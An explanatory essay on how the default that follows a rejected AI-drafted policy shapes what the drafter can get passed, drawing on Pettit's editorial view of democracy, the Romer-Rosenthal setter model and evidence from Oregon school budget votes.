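# Choosing the default outcome when citizens reject an AI-drafted policy

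## An AI that drafts, citizens who can only approve or reject

In approve-or-reject voting on AI-drafted policy, an AI system writes one proposal and citizens vote yes or no on it. Citizens cannot amend the text or put a rival text on the ballot. If a majority votes yes, the proposal becomes law. If a majority votes no, a rule that existed before the vote determines what takes effect instead. An old law may stay in force, a programme may close, or funding may end on a set date.

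The drafter, whom political scientists usually call the "agenda setter", is the only one who may write the proposal. The default, which the same literature calls the "reversion point" or the "status quo", is what takes effect after a rejection. Citizens can choose only between the draft and the default, so a yes vote is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. It shows that a majority preferred the draft to the default on that day, but the same majority might have preferred many other texts to the draft and had no way to show it.

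When a proposal needs a simple majority and only one question is in dispute, the decisive voter, whose approval gives the proposal its majority, is the median voter. Suppose 101 people vote on how late the town's buses should run, and each prefers a time closer to their own favourite over one further away. If they line up from the person who wants the earliest last bus to the person who wants the latest, the 51st person is the decisive voter. Whichever of two times she prefers, everyone on at least one side of her prefers it too, which makes at least 51 votes. If the rule required two thirds, a drafter who wanted the last bus to run earlier than the default would also have to persuade the 68th person in the line.

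Some American states use a similar arrangement for school budgets, which school boards draft and local voters approve or reject. Most of the evidence about the arrangement comes from human drafters such as these boards. No government is known to have given an AI the sole right to propose policies.

### Authors and editors

Having an AI draft policies for citizens to approve or reject has practical appeal. Few people have the time or training to write a transport code, a language model can produce one in minutes, and a vote leaves the final decision to citizens.

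Pettit (2004) makes a more principled case from political philosophy. *Depoliticizing Democracy* contrasts two views of what popular control of government is for. On the familiar view, democracy expresses the will of the people, mainly through referendums. On the view Pettit prefers, democracy makes government act on the considerations that everyone in open debate accepts as relevant, and only on those. Government can fail this standard by overlooking a policy that these considerations support (what he calls a false negative) or by adopting a policy that serves some faction and passing it off as the common good (a false positive). Elections guard against false negatives, because candidates compete to find policies that people will like. To guard against false positives, he wants citizens to have the power to contest what government does, as "editors of the laws and policies that the representatives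 author".

Pettit distinguishes three kinds of control that an editor has over a newspaper. She has virtual control over an article even if she never touches it, since she could have stopped it and so shares responsibility for it. She has inhibitory control when writers trim their articles because they expect her to object. She has interventional control when she objects and then rejects the article, amends it or negotiates changes with the writer.

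If an AI is the author and citizens are the editors, the approve-or-reject arrangement seems more defensible, because citizens can control the law without writing it. But the analogy is imperfect in several ways. A newspaper editor can amend and negotiate, whereas a voter here can only approve or reject. Re-election also guards against false negatives, meaning policies that citizens would welcome but that are never proposed. An AI drafter need not face re-election, and nobody else can propose a policy it leaves out. Pettit also did not have mass votes in mind. He sets government by plebiscite aside as infeasible and hostile to deliberation, and the editors he describes are individuals and groups who argue their case before courts, tribunals and ombudsmen. A majority vote gives a minority little protection when the majority is the faction that gains.

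The metaphor also leaves out what gets printed if the editor says no. An editor with other good articles ready can easily refuse a weak one, but an editor on deadline with nothing else to print will accept almost anything, and a writer who knows this has little reason to trim. Similarly, citizens who vote on an AI's draft have inhibitory control over the drafter only to the extent that they are willing to live with the default, which is what takes effect if they reject the draft.

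### How far AI drafting has gone

Governments have begun using AI to help write law while people still decide what to propose. In April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office under its secretariat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office will connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the daily effects of laws, and use AI to suggest updates to them. At the launch, the government projected that the system would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. BSA Law's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* (2025), a commentary from a Dubai law firm, treats the scheme as lawmaking under human supervision.

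In the United States, the furthest reported step is at the Department of Transportation, which planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini, as ProPublica revealed in January 2026. One employee recalled that the presenter at a demonstration for more than 100 staff claimed the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel wanted drafts ready for review by the White House's regulatory office within 30 days of the first idea, and a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Congress is also moving toward drafting with AI, but with less of a plan. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* reports that congressional rules allow AI to help draft a bill but not to finalize it, and that most of the staff members who spoke to reporters did not know the rules. The Next Web's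 *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which relays reporting by Politico, says House lawyers spend longer repairing such bills than they would have spent writing them from scratch. Babel's *Politico*, which draws on the same reporting, notes that there is no confirmed case of either chamber voting on a bill that AI wrote in full.

In all these cases humans still formally decide what to propose, but it is harder to check how much judgment they exercise. Bridget Dooling, who teaches law at Ohio State University, notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that federal agencies do not acknowledge AI use in particular rules, and that readers may fail to detect it. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that officials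 with more machine text than they can read may end up rubber-stamping it. One Transportation employee thought the presenter at the Gemini demonstration was picturing a future in which the staff's job is to proofread what the machine writes. An official in that position is close to a voter who can only approve or reject, except that the official can still change the text.

### Four things called the status quo

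People who vote no on a proposal often say they want to keep the status quo. That can mean at least four things: the law as written, last year's budget, current living conditions, or the conditions that will follow a rejection. These may all match in a year when little changes, but if a bus service's contract is about to end, residents have the service now and could lose it after a rejection.

Suppose a town's ordinance requires a bus every twenty minutes until midnight. The town paid a private company $4 million last year to run the service. Since then, wages and fuel prices have risen by 10 percent, and the company is short of drivers. It now sends a bus every half hour and stops at nine in the evening, though nobody has amended the ordinance. The contract ends on 31 December, and no rule extends it. In early December, the town votes on a new contract that an AI has drafted.

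| What "the status quo" might mean | What it is in this town |
| --- | --- |
| The law as written | A bus every twenty minutes until midnight |
| Last year's money | $4 million, which now buys about 9 percent less service than a year ago |
| The conditions people now live in | A bus every half hour until nine |
| The conditions that will follow a rejection | No buses from 1 January |

Only the last row is the default. A resident who votes no to keep the half-hourly bus misunderstands the choice, and so does her neighbour who votes no because the ordinance guarantees buses until midnight. The ordinance would remain unchanged after a rejection, but without a contract no one would drive the buses.

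The town could have tied its default to any of the other rows. It could have continued last year's $4 million payment until voters approved a new contract, though that would not preserve last year's bus service. It could instead have required the company to keep its present timetable for another six months, or committed itself to meeting the ordinance's standard at any price. Each rule could fairly be described as preserving the status quo, but each would leave people with a different service after a no vote.

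Voters also have to forecast what would happen after a rejection, whereas they can look up the ordinance and the payment, and time the bus at the stop. The company might agree to a short extension at a higher price, or the council might find emergency money, but nobody can be certain of either on polling day.

A yes-or-no question also makes it easy for voters to forget that they are choosing between two outcomes. Pettit argues that voters asked whether to legalise prostitution will often answer according to what they think of prostitution, although the real choice is between a regulated trade and one in the criminal underworld. He reports no data for this. His argument applies easily to the town, where a resident may vote on whether the new contract is a good one when her choice is between that contract and no bus.

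### When the drafter's aims differ from the citizens'

The problem assumes that the drafter's aims differ somewhat from the citizens'. For an AI system, "aims" can simply mean the outcomes it tends to favour in its drafts. Suppose the decisive voter would most like the last bus to leave at ten, and the drafter aims for the same time. It proposes ten o'clock and she votes yes, whether the default is buses until nine or no buses at all. The default then matters only by accident, for instance if she misreads the draft or the vote comes too late to replace the contract.

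The nearest evidence on how likely an AI drafter's aims are to match so well comes from an experiment on constitutions. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) describes how six families of language models each drafted a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In every session a single model played six or seven characters, among them an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted on clauses. Forty sessions produced 627 clauses. All the models converged on a common core of protections, such as due process and freedom from arbitrary termination, but each family had a different emphasis beyond that core. Half of the Z-AI model's clauses covered cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12 percent of GPT-OSS's. Red lines and harm made up about a fifth of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, but roughly 8 percent of those from Mistral and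 Z-AI.

These are differences in theme, and a model that writes more about harm would not necessarily propose a different bus timetable. Ricaud and Galushko did not measure the direction of each model's bias, and their community was imaginary, so there were no human citizens' wishes to compare the drafts with. Still, the result suggests that a draft would match a public's wishes perfectly only by luck, because constitutions that vary this much with the choice of model cannot all be the one that public would like best.

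An AI drafter may also adopt the aims of whoever instructs it. Ascher notes that language models generally follow users' instructions and tend to tell users what they want to hear, so officials under pressure may steer a model, knowingly or not, towards the conclusion they prefer. A critic in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) has a similar worry about the company behind the model, and names Grok, whose answers others have criticized for following its owner's opinions. In such cases the draft's slant comes from people, but voters who can only approve or reject it are no better off.

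Even a small, innocent gap between the drafter's preferences and the residents' can matter. Suppose the drafter in the bus town gives slightly more weight to low spending than residents do and favors a last bus at seven, while the decisive voter still wants ten. If rejection meant that buses kept running until nine, she would reject the seven o'clock draft. If rejection means no buses at all, she will probably approve it, and the count will record her as a supporter, though neither her preferences nor the drafter's have changed. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal built the setter model, which calculates exactly how far a bad default lets the drafter depart from what the decisive voter wants.

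## Why a worse default gives the drafter more power

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built their model in reply to a standard result in economics. If two candidates compete for office by promising a level of public spending, each gains votes by moving towards the median voter's favourite level, so the winner promises roughly that level, whatever the default is. Romer and Rosenthal's model has a single drafter and no rival budget on the ballot, so the median voter cannot hold out for the amount she likes best.

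The drafter in their model wants the largest budget it can get, though not necessarily out of greed. A school superintendent, one of their typical cases, may sincerely believe that schools need more money than residents want to give. The analysis barely changes if the drafter wants a large budget but not an unlimited one, and this version better fits an AI system whose drafts lean in one direction.

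### From the default to the draft that passes

Suppose the policy is a single number, such as a town's yearly spending on a service. Call the decisive voter's ideal m, the drafter's ideal s and the default q, and let s be higher than m. The decisive voter judges a policy only by its distance from m, so spending 10 too much is as bad to her as spending 10 too little. She votes yes if the draft is at least as close to m as the default is.

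If q is below m, the default misses her ideal by m − q. She will accept any draft that misses by no more than that in either direction, so her acceptance range runs from q to m + (m − q), or 2m − q. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, calls the upper end her "reservation policy"; when the default is zero, it is twice her ideal. The drafter wants to get as close to s as it can, so it proposes s or 2m − q, whichever is smaller.

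As in the bus example, her approval is enough to pass the draft if the other voters also judge by distance. Each voter prefers the option on their side of the midpoint between the default and the draft, and when the draft is 2m − q, that midpoint is m.

If the default q instead lies between m and s, the decisive voter rejects any draft the drafter would like better than q, because it is further from m than q is, and the default stands. If q is above s, the drafter and the decisive voter both want a lower number. The drafter proposes s, and the voter accepts because s is closer to her ideal than q is.

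Now put m at 100 and s at 170.

| Default | Drafts the decisive voter would accept | What takes effect | Distance from her ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 200 | 170 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 to 160 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 to 120 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 only | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 50 to 150 | 150 (the default stands) | 50 |
| 200 | 0 to 200 | 170 | 70 |

Between 100 and 30, every unit off the default adds a unit to the draft that passes. At 30 the drafter gets its full 170, and a still worse default gives it nothing more. The best default for the decisive voter is her own ideal, because then no other draft can pass. (Other voters would choose differently: someone who wants 160 is delighted with a default of 40.)

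With a default of 80 or 40, the decisive voter gains nothing from the vote, because the policy that passes is exactly as far above 100 as the default is below it. The drafter takes the whole gain from replacing the default. With a default of 0, the voter gains somewhat, since 170 is closer to 100 than 0 is, but only because the drafter prefers 170 to the 200 she would have accepted.

The size of the majority is a poor guide to how well the draft suits citizens. With a default of 40 and a draft of 160, the midpoint is 100 and the proposal barely passes. With a default of 0 and a draft of 170, the midpoint falls to 85. Everyone who wants at least 85 then votes yes, so the draft wins by more even though it is worse for the decisive voter.

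The exact numbers assume that she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If each unit above 100 bothered her twice as much as each unit below it, the largest draft she would accept over a default of 40 would be 130 rather than 160. The direction of the effect does not depend on that assumption. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter's preferences have a single peak, meaning she likes a budget less the further it moves above or below her ideal. They prove that if the default is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it further can never reduce the budget that passes and will usually raise it. The proof requires the default and the draft to be funded under the same tax rules, so that the vote is only about how much to spend. A voter who prefers a large budget to a default of 80 must also prefer it to a default of 40, which is further below her ideal, so the drafter loses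 no votes when the default falls.

### Why a tax without a vote can help voters

Romer and Rosenthal show that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, even though requiring approval for every dollar seems to give voters the most control. In a town that requires a vote on all taxes, the default is no taxes and therefore no service. Officials can then ask for a great deal, because the alternative is so bad.

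In the running example, a rule that allows no spending without a vote leads to spending of 170, while a rule that lets the drafter spend 80 without a vote leads to 120. Any allowance between 30 and 170 leaves the decisive voter closer to her ideal than an allowance of zero does. Even at 150, where the drafter spends its allowance and never wins a vote, she is better off than with a veto over all spending.

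The result means that a right to reject can be worth less than it looks when rejecting the draft leaves nothing in its place. Romer and Rosenthal thought agencies might prefer low defaults for this reason, and warned that sunset laws could strengthen the agencies they were supposed to discipline. The result does not mean that voters should hand over as much power as possible. An allowance of 150 is much worse for the voter than one of 100, and whoever writes the rule has to guess where her ideal is.

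### Defaults that are worse for everyone

So far the default has differed from the draft only in its position on the disputed question. Often it is also worse in ways unrelated to the dispute. In the bus town, residents disagree about whether the last bus should leave at eight, ten or midnight, but if the contract lapses and there are no buses, they all lose. An old law that courts can no longer apply consistently, or a benefit system whose computers keep failing, is also a bad default for people on every side. Its position on the disputed question may be exactly right, yet people would give something up to be rid of it.

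To include this, let p be the default's position on the disputed question and D its quality loss, the extra harm it does to everyone. It also helps to measure the decisive voter's dissatisfaction by the square of the distance from her ideal, so that missing by 20 is four times as bad as missing by 10. She then accepts a draft x if

(x − m)² ≤ (p − m)² + D.

The highest draft she will accept is m + √((p − m)² + D). The drafter gets the smaller of that and s. When D is zero, the results are the same as before.

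Suppose the default is at the citizen's ideal of 100 but has a quality loss of 400. She will accept any draft whose squared distance from 100 is at most 400, so the drafter can go up to 120. A default of 80 with no quality loss gives the same outcome. Placing the default where citizens want it therefore does not protect them if it works badly.

The square root also means that the first loss of quality helps the drafter most. With p at 100, a quality loss of 100 raises the highest acceptable draft from 100 to 110, while another 100 adds only about 4 more. With p at 40, a quality loss of 400 raises it from 160 to just over 163. A well-placed default therefore loses its protective value quickly as its quality falls, though the drafter would need a quality loss of 4,900 to get its full 170 from a default at 100.

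Quality loss can also let the drafter replace a default that would otherwise have stood. A sound default of 120 stands because no alternative is better for both the drafter and the decisive voter. If the same default has a quality loss of 400, the voter will accept anything up to about 128, so the drafter can win her vote for a policy further from her ideal.

Another theorem of Romer and Rosenthal gives the same result without squared distances. If no voter prefers default B to default A, and at least one voter strictly prefers A, then the largest budget that can pass against B is at least as large as the largest that can pass against A, provided some budget can pass against each. This is because anyone who would vote for a budget rather than keep A would also vote for it rather than keep B. The result depends on how much voters like each default, not on how much money it would spend.

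### The old bridge

Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. It must demolish the old bridge to build the new one, and a special tax will pay for the work. Three voters decide by majority. For simplicity, all three value the old bridge equally, but they differ in how much they want to spend on a new one. The department wants to spend as much as possible.

Each voter has a limit, which is the price of the most expensive new bridge she would prefer to the old one. The department needs two votes, so it can spend up to the second-highest of the three limits. If the old bridge gets worse, all the limits rise, and so does the cost of the bridge that passes. If the old bridge is good enough, no new one passes.

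In a cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size depends on traffic, construction costs and so on. The condition of the old bridge should affect whether to replace it, but not how large to make the replacement, because the old bridge will be gone either way. Approve-or-reject voting combines the two decisions, so voters who badly need a new bridge have to accept the one the department proposes.

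In the worst cases, the new bridge is so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one, but they approve it because a cheaper one is not on the ballot. If the department wants to spend no more than the voter who wants the most expensive bridge, it won't propose one that costs more than her ideal. She then has no reason to want a cheaper bridge, though the other two voters still pay for a more expensive one than they want.

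The example also shows that the median voter is not always decisive. Some voters tolerate overspending much better than others, so the order of the three limits can change as the old bridge deteriorates. In the case Romer and Rosenthal draw, each of the three voters is decisive for some conditions of the old bridge. This doesn't happen in the running example because everyone in it judges by distance in the same way. With quality loss, the median voter stays decisive if dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance and D is the same for everyone. If losing the buses hurts people without cars much more than drivers, someone other than the median voter could decide the result.

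Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that having a single drafter has an advantage. If anyone could propose a design and the old bridge were of middling quality, every option could lose to some other option, and the three voters might never settle on one. A single drafter always produces a decision, which matters in a town whose bridge is falling down, though the decision may not be a good one.

### Defaults that nobody can predict

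An uncertain default can also help the drafter. Suppose the town's contract ends and nobody knows what the council will do next. Spending might end up at 85 or at 115, with equal chances. Both outcomes miss the decisive voter's ideal of 100 by 15, even though they average 100, so she would accept a certain 115 rather than take the gamble.

With squared distances, her expected dissatisfaction with any default that has mean μ and variance σ² is (μ − m)² + σ². Variance therefore replaces quality loss in the formula. Here the mean is 100 and the variance is 225, so the highest draft she will accept is 100 + √225, or 115.

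The rule depends on squared distances. Another default with the same mean and variance sets spending at 100 with a probability of three quarters, and at 70 or 130 with a probability of one eighth each. With squared distances, she again accepts 115. If her dissatisfaction grows only in proportion to distance, the average miss is 7.5, and she accepts no more than 107.5. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), a model of a proposer and a single voter, has a similar dependence. With squared distances and a default of zero, the voter accepts any positive draft up to twice her expected ideal, but with linear losses her expected ideal is not enough to predict her vote.

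In that model the voter is unsure of her own ideal rather than of the default. This gives the proposer no extra power, because it adds the same amount to her expected dissatisfaction with the draft and with the default. Uncertainty widens the range of drafts she will accept only when the default is less predictable than the draft. If the draft's effects are also unpredictable, its variance goes on the other side of the inequality. In the example, a new transport code with a variance of 225 would lose the whole advantage, and the decisive voter would accept it only if its expected position were 100. An AI drafter that proposes something novel may therefore face more resistance than one whose draft has well-understood effects.

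The calculation assumes that the drafter knows no more about the default than voters do. *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) studies a case where only the drafter knows what a rejection will bring, and only the voters know their own preferences. Voters can then treat the draft as a clue about the default. In the equilibrium Banks identifies, the drafter asks for less than it would if voters knew the default, and its draft is more likely to pass.

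### What the model takes for granted

Looking back in *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The setter model assumes there is only one vote. This matters a great deal because, in the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), a drafter who can make a series of proposals gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default. The setter model also assumes that voters decide independently, without trading votes across issues, and that the law sets a default the drafter cannot change. An AI system that both drafts a policy and runs the service it covers might not satisfy that last condition.

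The drafter also has no competitors. If citizens could put their own text on the ballot after rejecting a draft, they would have something better to fall back on. Suppose they could be sure of passing a text at 100, but organising the petition was as bad for the decisive voter as a quality loss of 400. The drafter could still get 120, because the decisive voter's fallback would be as good as a default at her ideal with D at 400. A right of proposal that was reliable and easy to use would restrain the drafter much more than one that was hard to use. In *Political resource allocation*, a model of voter initiatives, the effect of initiatives depends on how badly representatives' aims diverge from voters' and on how uncertain voters' preferences are.

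Finally, we assume that the drafter knows exactly what each voter wants and that everybody votes. A drafter who wants the largest possible budget should then win every vote with about 50 percent in favor. Real drafters are less precise. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) report in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* that 142 of 544 New York school districts lost their first budget vote for the 1975–76 school year.

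Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had already dropped the assumption of full turnout. In this version, each citizen votes with a fixed probability that the drafter knows and the proposal does not affect. The drafter knows what people want but not who will vote. As a result, according to Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, a drafter that tries to maximize its expected budget may aim for a yes vote other than 50 percent, and a higher default may either raise or lower its proposal.

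A better default could lead the drafter to request more. Suppose that, depending on turnout, the decisive voter wants spending of 100 with a probability of 0.6 and 90 with a probability of 0.4. With a default of 74, the first would accept up to 126 and the second up to 106. The drafter can request 106 and be sure of winning, or request 126 and risk falling back to 74, which gives an average of 105.2. It therefore requests 106. If the default is 76 instead, the safe request is 104, while requesting 124 gives an average of 104.8, so the drafter takes the risk. The default rose by 2 and the proposal rose by 18, because the drafter would lose less if voters rejected the larger request. Average spending still fell slightly, from 106 to 104.8.

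In the single-vote version of Evdokimov's model, a drafter that knows who will vote but not what they want must either propose something the decisive voter would accept whatever her preferences turn out to be, or ask for more and risk rejection.

Either kind of ignorance on the drafter's part can protect citizens. With a default of 74, a drafter that could predict turnout perfectly would ask for either 126 or 106, depending on turnout, and would average 118 instead of 106. Better forecasting would therefore raise average spending by 12 with the same default and the same preferences. An AI drafter with detailed data on citizens might forecast better than a school superintendent, though this is conjecture.

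When turnout is uncertain, we cannot tell from theory alone whether a higher default will lead the drafter to request less. Researchers could test this in Oregon's school districts, where default budgets varied widely and were often zero.

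## What school budget votes show

Oregon's school districts were a good test of the setter model because their rules came close to its assumptions. The state constitution largely determined what a school board could spend if residents rejected its budget, and researchers could compare the budgets boards drafted when that default was good with those they drafted when it was bad.

### Oregon's old rule

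Under the state constitution, a district could have a "tax base", an amount of property tax it could collect every year without asking voters. The rule dated from 1916. A base could grow by no more than 6 percent a year unless voters approved a larger one. A district that wanted to collect more than its base had to win a vote. If it lost, it had only its base, a payment from a regional education district, and state aid.

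In many districts this was too little to open the schools, and some had no tax base at all. Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, counted 100 such districts out of 303.

Voters decided on the property tax levy rather than the whole budget. According to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985), schools could raise no other tax, so the levy had to cover the gap between planned spending and other income. When state aid or timber revenue fell, a board had to ask for a much larger levy just to keep the same budget, and residents could face a steep tax increase that would not improve the schools.

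After a defeat, a school board could hold another vote. According to Ladha and colleagues, state law allowed up to six budget votes in 1971, and never more than eight in any year. By 1985 a board could also hold an extra vote if its schools would otherwise close before the next regular date, as long as it asked for no more than voters had last rejected. Some districts still failed to win a vote in time and closed their schools for several months. Closures were rare, as one would expect if boards mainly used the threat of closure to win votes, but they showed that the threat was real.

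### How much more boards asked for when schools could close

Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that voted in 1971 on their budgets for the next school year. Sixty-nine passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth.

To isolate the effect of the default, the researchers first had to estimate how much residents would have wanted to spend anyway. They predicted this from household income, the number of schoolchildren per family, and how much an extra dollar per pupil would cost a typical household in tax. They then added two terms for the default:

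ln E = demand + aH + b ln Z + error

Here E is the board's proposed spending per pupil. The threat threshold is the default budget at or below which a service cannot operate at all. H is 1 if the default is at or below this threshold and 0 if it is above. Z is the default or the threshold, whichever is larger. The formula therefore allows spending to jump at the threshold and to change gradually above it. Below the threshold, the exact default makes no difference, because the school is closed whether the district has $50 per pupil or $150.

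The researchers estimated the threshold by finding the value that best fitted the proposals, about $211 per pupil, rather than calculating it from school accounts. Boards with defaults just below it proposed about 14.3 percent more than boards with defaults just above it. In an average district, the difference was roughly $100 per pupil, when the average first proposal was $957. The percentage estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 4 to 26 percent at two standard errors either way.

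Above the threshold, the simple setter model fits the results less well. Districts with a 10 percent higher default proposed about 1.8 percent more, whereas under the model a well-informed drafter facing a default below the decisive voter's ideal should ask for less as the default improves. On these estimates, a district with a default of about $430 would have proposed as much as a similar district whose schools were at risk of closing.

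Uncertain turnout could explain this, as in the earlier example where a higher default led to a larger request. Alternatively, districts where people wanted expensive schools may have ended up with both high defaults and high spending, because voters could raise the default by approving a larger tax base. In either case, Oregon's figures support the claim that a default that closes schools has a different effect from one that keeps them open. They do not show that every further improvement in the default restrains the drafter. If this carries over from school boards to an AI drafter, ruling out a shutdown would matter more than getting the default exactly right.

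Districts that held no vote provide separate evidence about what boards wanted. Romer and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on Oregon, report that these districts as a group spent over 99 percent of what they could spend without a vote. Portland, for example, had a default so high that its board usually did not need one. If such boards had been trying to match the median voter's preferred budget, some would presumably have spent well below the limit.

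### State aid that voters overlooked

Oregon's school districts received an average of $229 per pupil in state aid whether or not voters approved the budget, so the aid was part of the default. Ladha and colleagues estimated that the share of this aid voters failed to take into account was 0.97, with a standard error of 0.20. The data rule out voters counting all of the aid but are consistent with them counting none of it.

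Suppose a district could raise $150 per pupil without a vote and received another $229 from the state. Its true default was $379. Voters who overlooked the aid would see only $150, which is below the threshold, and would accept a larger budget to keep the schools open. Ladha and colleagues calculate that almost every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted the aid. In a substantial number of districts, then, boards may have gained the extra 14.3 percent from a default that looked worse than it was. (The $211 is the point at which proposals jump, given what voters seem to have counted. It does not measure what it cost to open a school.)

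Aid that voters overlooked also increased spending directly. Voters approved the local levy they would have wanted without the aid, and the board spent the aid on top of it. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by roughly 30 percent without reducing local taxes. Economists call this the "flypaper effect" because the money sticks with the body that receives it.

However, the researchers inferred what voters knew from school spending and did not ask them directly. If residents had known about the aid, they would have treated it partly as extra income and taken some of it as lower taxes, so a dollar of aid would have raised school spending by much less than a dollar. It raised spending by about a dollar, and the researchers attribute the difference to ignorance of the aid. Anything else that kept aid in the school budget, such as a shared belief that school aid should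 go to schools, could produce the same result.

Later evidence from Oregon conflicts with the finding on aid but supports the one on threats. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar, which is nearly the opposite of the flypaper effect. These districts also relied on inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. Romer and colleagues generally rejected a flypaper effect in New York too, although the state gave aid there by matching local spending up to a limit.

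The two Oregon studies may have reached different results because voters became better informed, though this is only a guess. The Legislative Revenue Office reports that the legislature changed the explanations on levy ballots at almost every session in the 15 years before 1985, but it also notes a dispute about whether longer explanations inform voters or confuse them.

### Close votes and second attempts

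Oregon's school boards lost 42 of their 111 first votes, although a drafter with perfect information would never lose. Ladha and colleagues explain these losses by assuming that boards sometimes misjudged what voters would accept. They estimate the size of these mistakes from the relationship between proposed spending and the vote. If a board overestimates how much spending its voters will accept, its proposal should be unusually high for a district of that kind and its yes vote unusually low.

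The researchers found that, in an average district, asking for $50 too much per pupil would have cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent. The typical mistake was about $40 in either direction, so boards seem to have judged their voters fairly well.

A board that tried to propose what the median voter wanted would lose votes if it guessed too high, so the link between high requests and low votes does not prove that boards wanted the largest possible budgets. The comparison between defaults above and below the threshold is better evidence that they did, because a board aiming for the median voter's ideal would have no reason to ask for more when rejection would close the schools.

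Boards barely changed their requests after a defeat. Of the 42 boards that lost the first vote, 16 asked for the same amount again and 3 asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only 10 cut their request by more than 2 percent. The average request fell from $985 to $973, yet 25 of the 42 then passed.

Voters may have changed more between votes than the budgets did. Ladha and colleagues cite the economist Daniel Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan school district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged. Turnout was higher the second time, especially among women with school-age children, who tended to vote yes. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some people switched to yes as a closure came nearer. The legal default was the same at each vote, but some people may not have taken it seriously until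 the second. Only 17 districts held a third vote, too few to show what boards learned from losing.

### The 1987 safety net

All these Oregon estimates compare different districts, and Oregon did not assign defaults at random. Districts with low tax bases might have grown faster, for instance, or had more voters who distrusted the school board. Income, tax cost and family size capture only some of these differences. In Ladha and colleagues' model, the unexplained variation in first proposals was nearly eight times the variation attributed to boards' mistakes. A stronger test would compare the same districts under different defaults.

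For years, Oregon's voters refused to make such a change. Between 1969 and 1974 they rejected three statewide proposals to update school tax bases. In 1977 the legislature proposed a "safety net" that would have let a school board, after two defeats, collect the previous year's levy plus 6 percent, provided that this was no more than a levy voters had already rejected. Only about 31 percent voted for it.

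The simple version of the setter model doesn't explain these refusals well, because it implies that a better default would have left most of these voters better off. Voters may have refused partly because some of the measures included other things, such as the 3 percent sales tax in the 1969 plan. The Legislative Revenue Office also mentions fears of losing local control and of higher taxes and spending. People who want very little school spending may prefer a bad default if they think the budget has a good chance of failing. A vote on the default is itself an approve-or-reject vote, so in 1977 nobody could vote for a safety net without the extra 6 percent.

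In 1979 the legislature tried to give voters an option between the full request and the default. The "A-B ballot" required a board to split its request in two. Part A covered the levy from a base year plus an allowance for growth, which was usually enough to prevent a closure. Part B covered everything above that. Voters could approve A and reject B, so they could oppose the board's more ambitious plans without necessarily risking a closure.

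Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, predict that a drafter who can choose will make one proposal rather than two. If a modest proposal is on the same ballot, voters who reject the larger one have a better fallback than the legal default.

Oregon's experience with the A-B ballot does not show how well such an option restrains spending, because the state gave homeowners tax relief on A levies and new tax bases but not on B levies. Property tax levies then rose by 17.5 percent in 1980 and 20.5 percent in 1981, until the state could no longer afford the relief it had planned. Another law required districts that had exceeded their tax base to ask voters for a new one. Partly because of this law and the tax relief, the number of districts operating within their base rose from about 30 in 1978–79 to 171 in 1985–86. Voters who had rejected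 better defaults for the whole state often approved one for their own district, at least when it lowered their tax bill.

Oregon voters finally approved a statewide safety net on 19 May 1987, with 55.5 percent in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. Without another vote, a district could now collect as much property tax for its operations as it had the year before. If a board found that its schools might close for lack of money, it had to use this power and adjust its budget to keep them open. Unlike the 1977 plan, the measure did not allow this amount to grow. Its ballot title included the phrase "to prevent school closures".

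Before 1987, the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the setter model again in *The twilight of the setter?* They found that the safety net "sharply limited" boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default. Their abstract does not give the size of the effect.

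The design deals with the main weakness of the 1971 comparison, because a district's long-standing traits, such as a preference for expensive schools, cannot explain why its board lost bargaining power when the rule changed. But other changes in Oregon during those years could also have affected budgets. Districts whose tax bases already covered their costs are a useful check, because they went through the same economic changes but the safety net barely changed their defaults.

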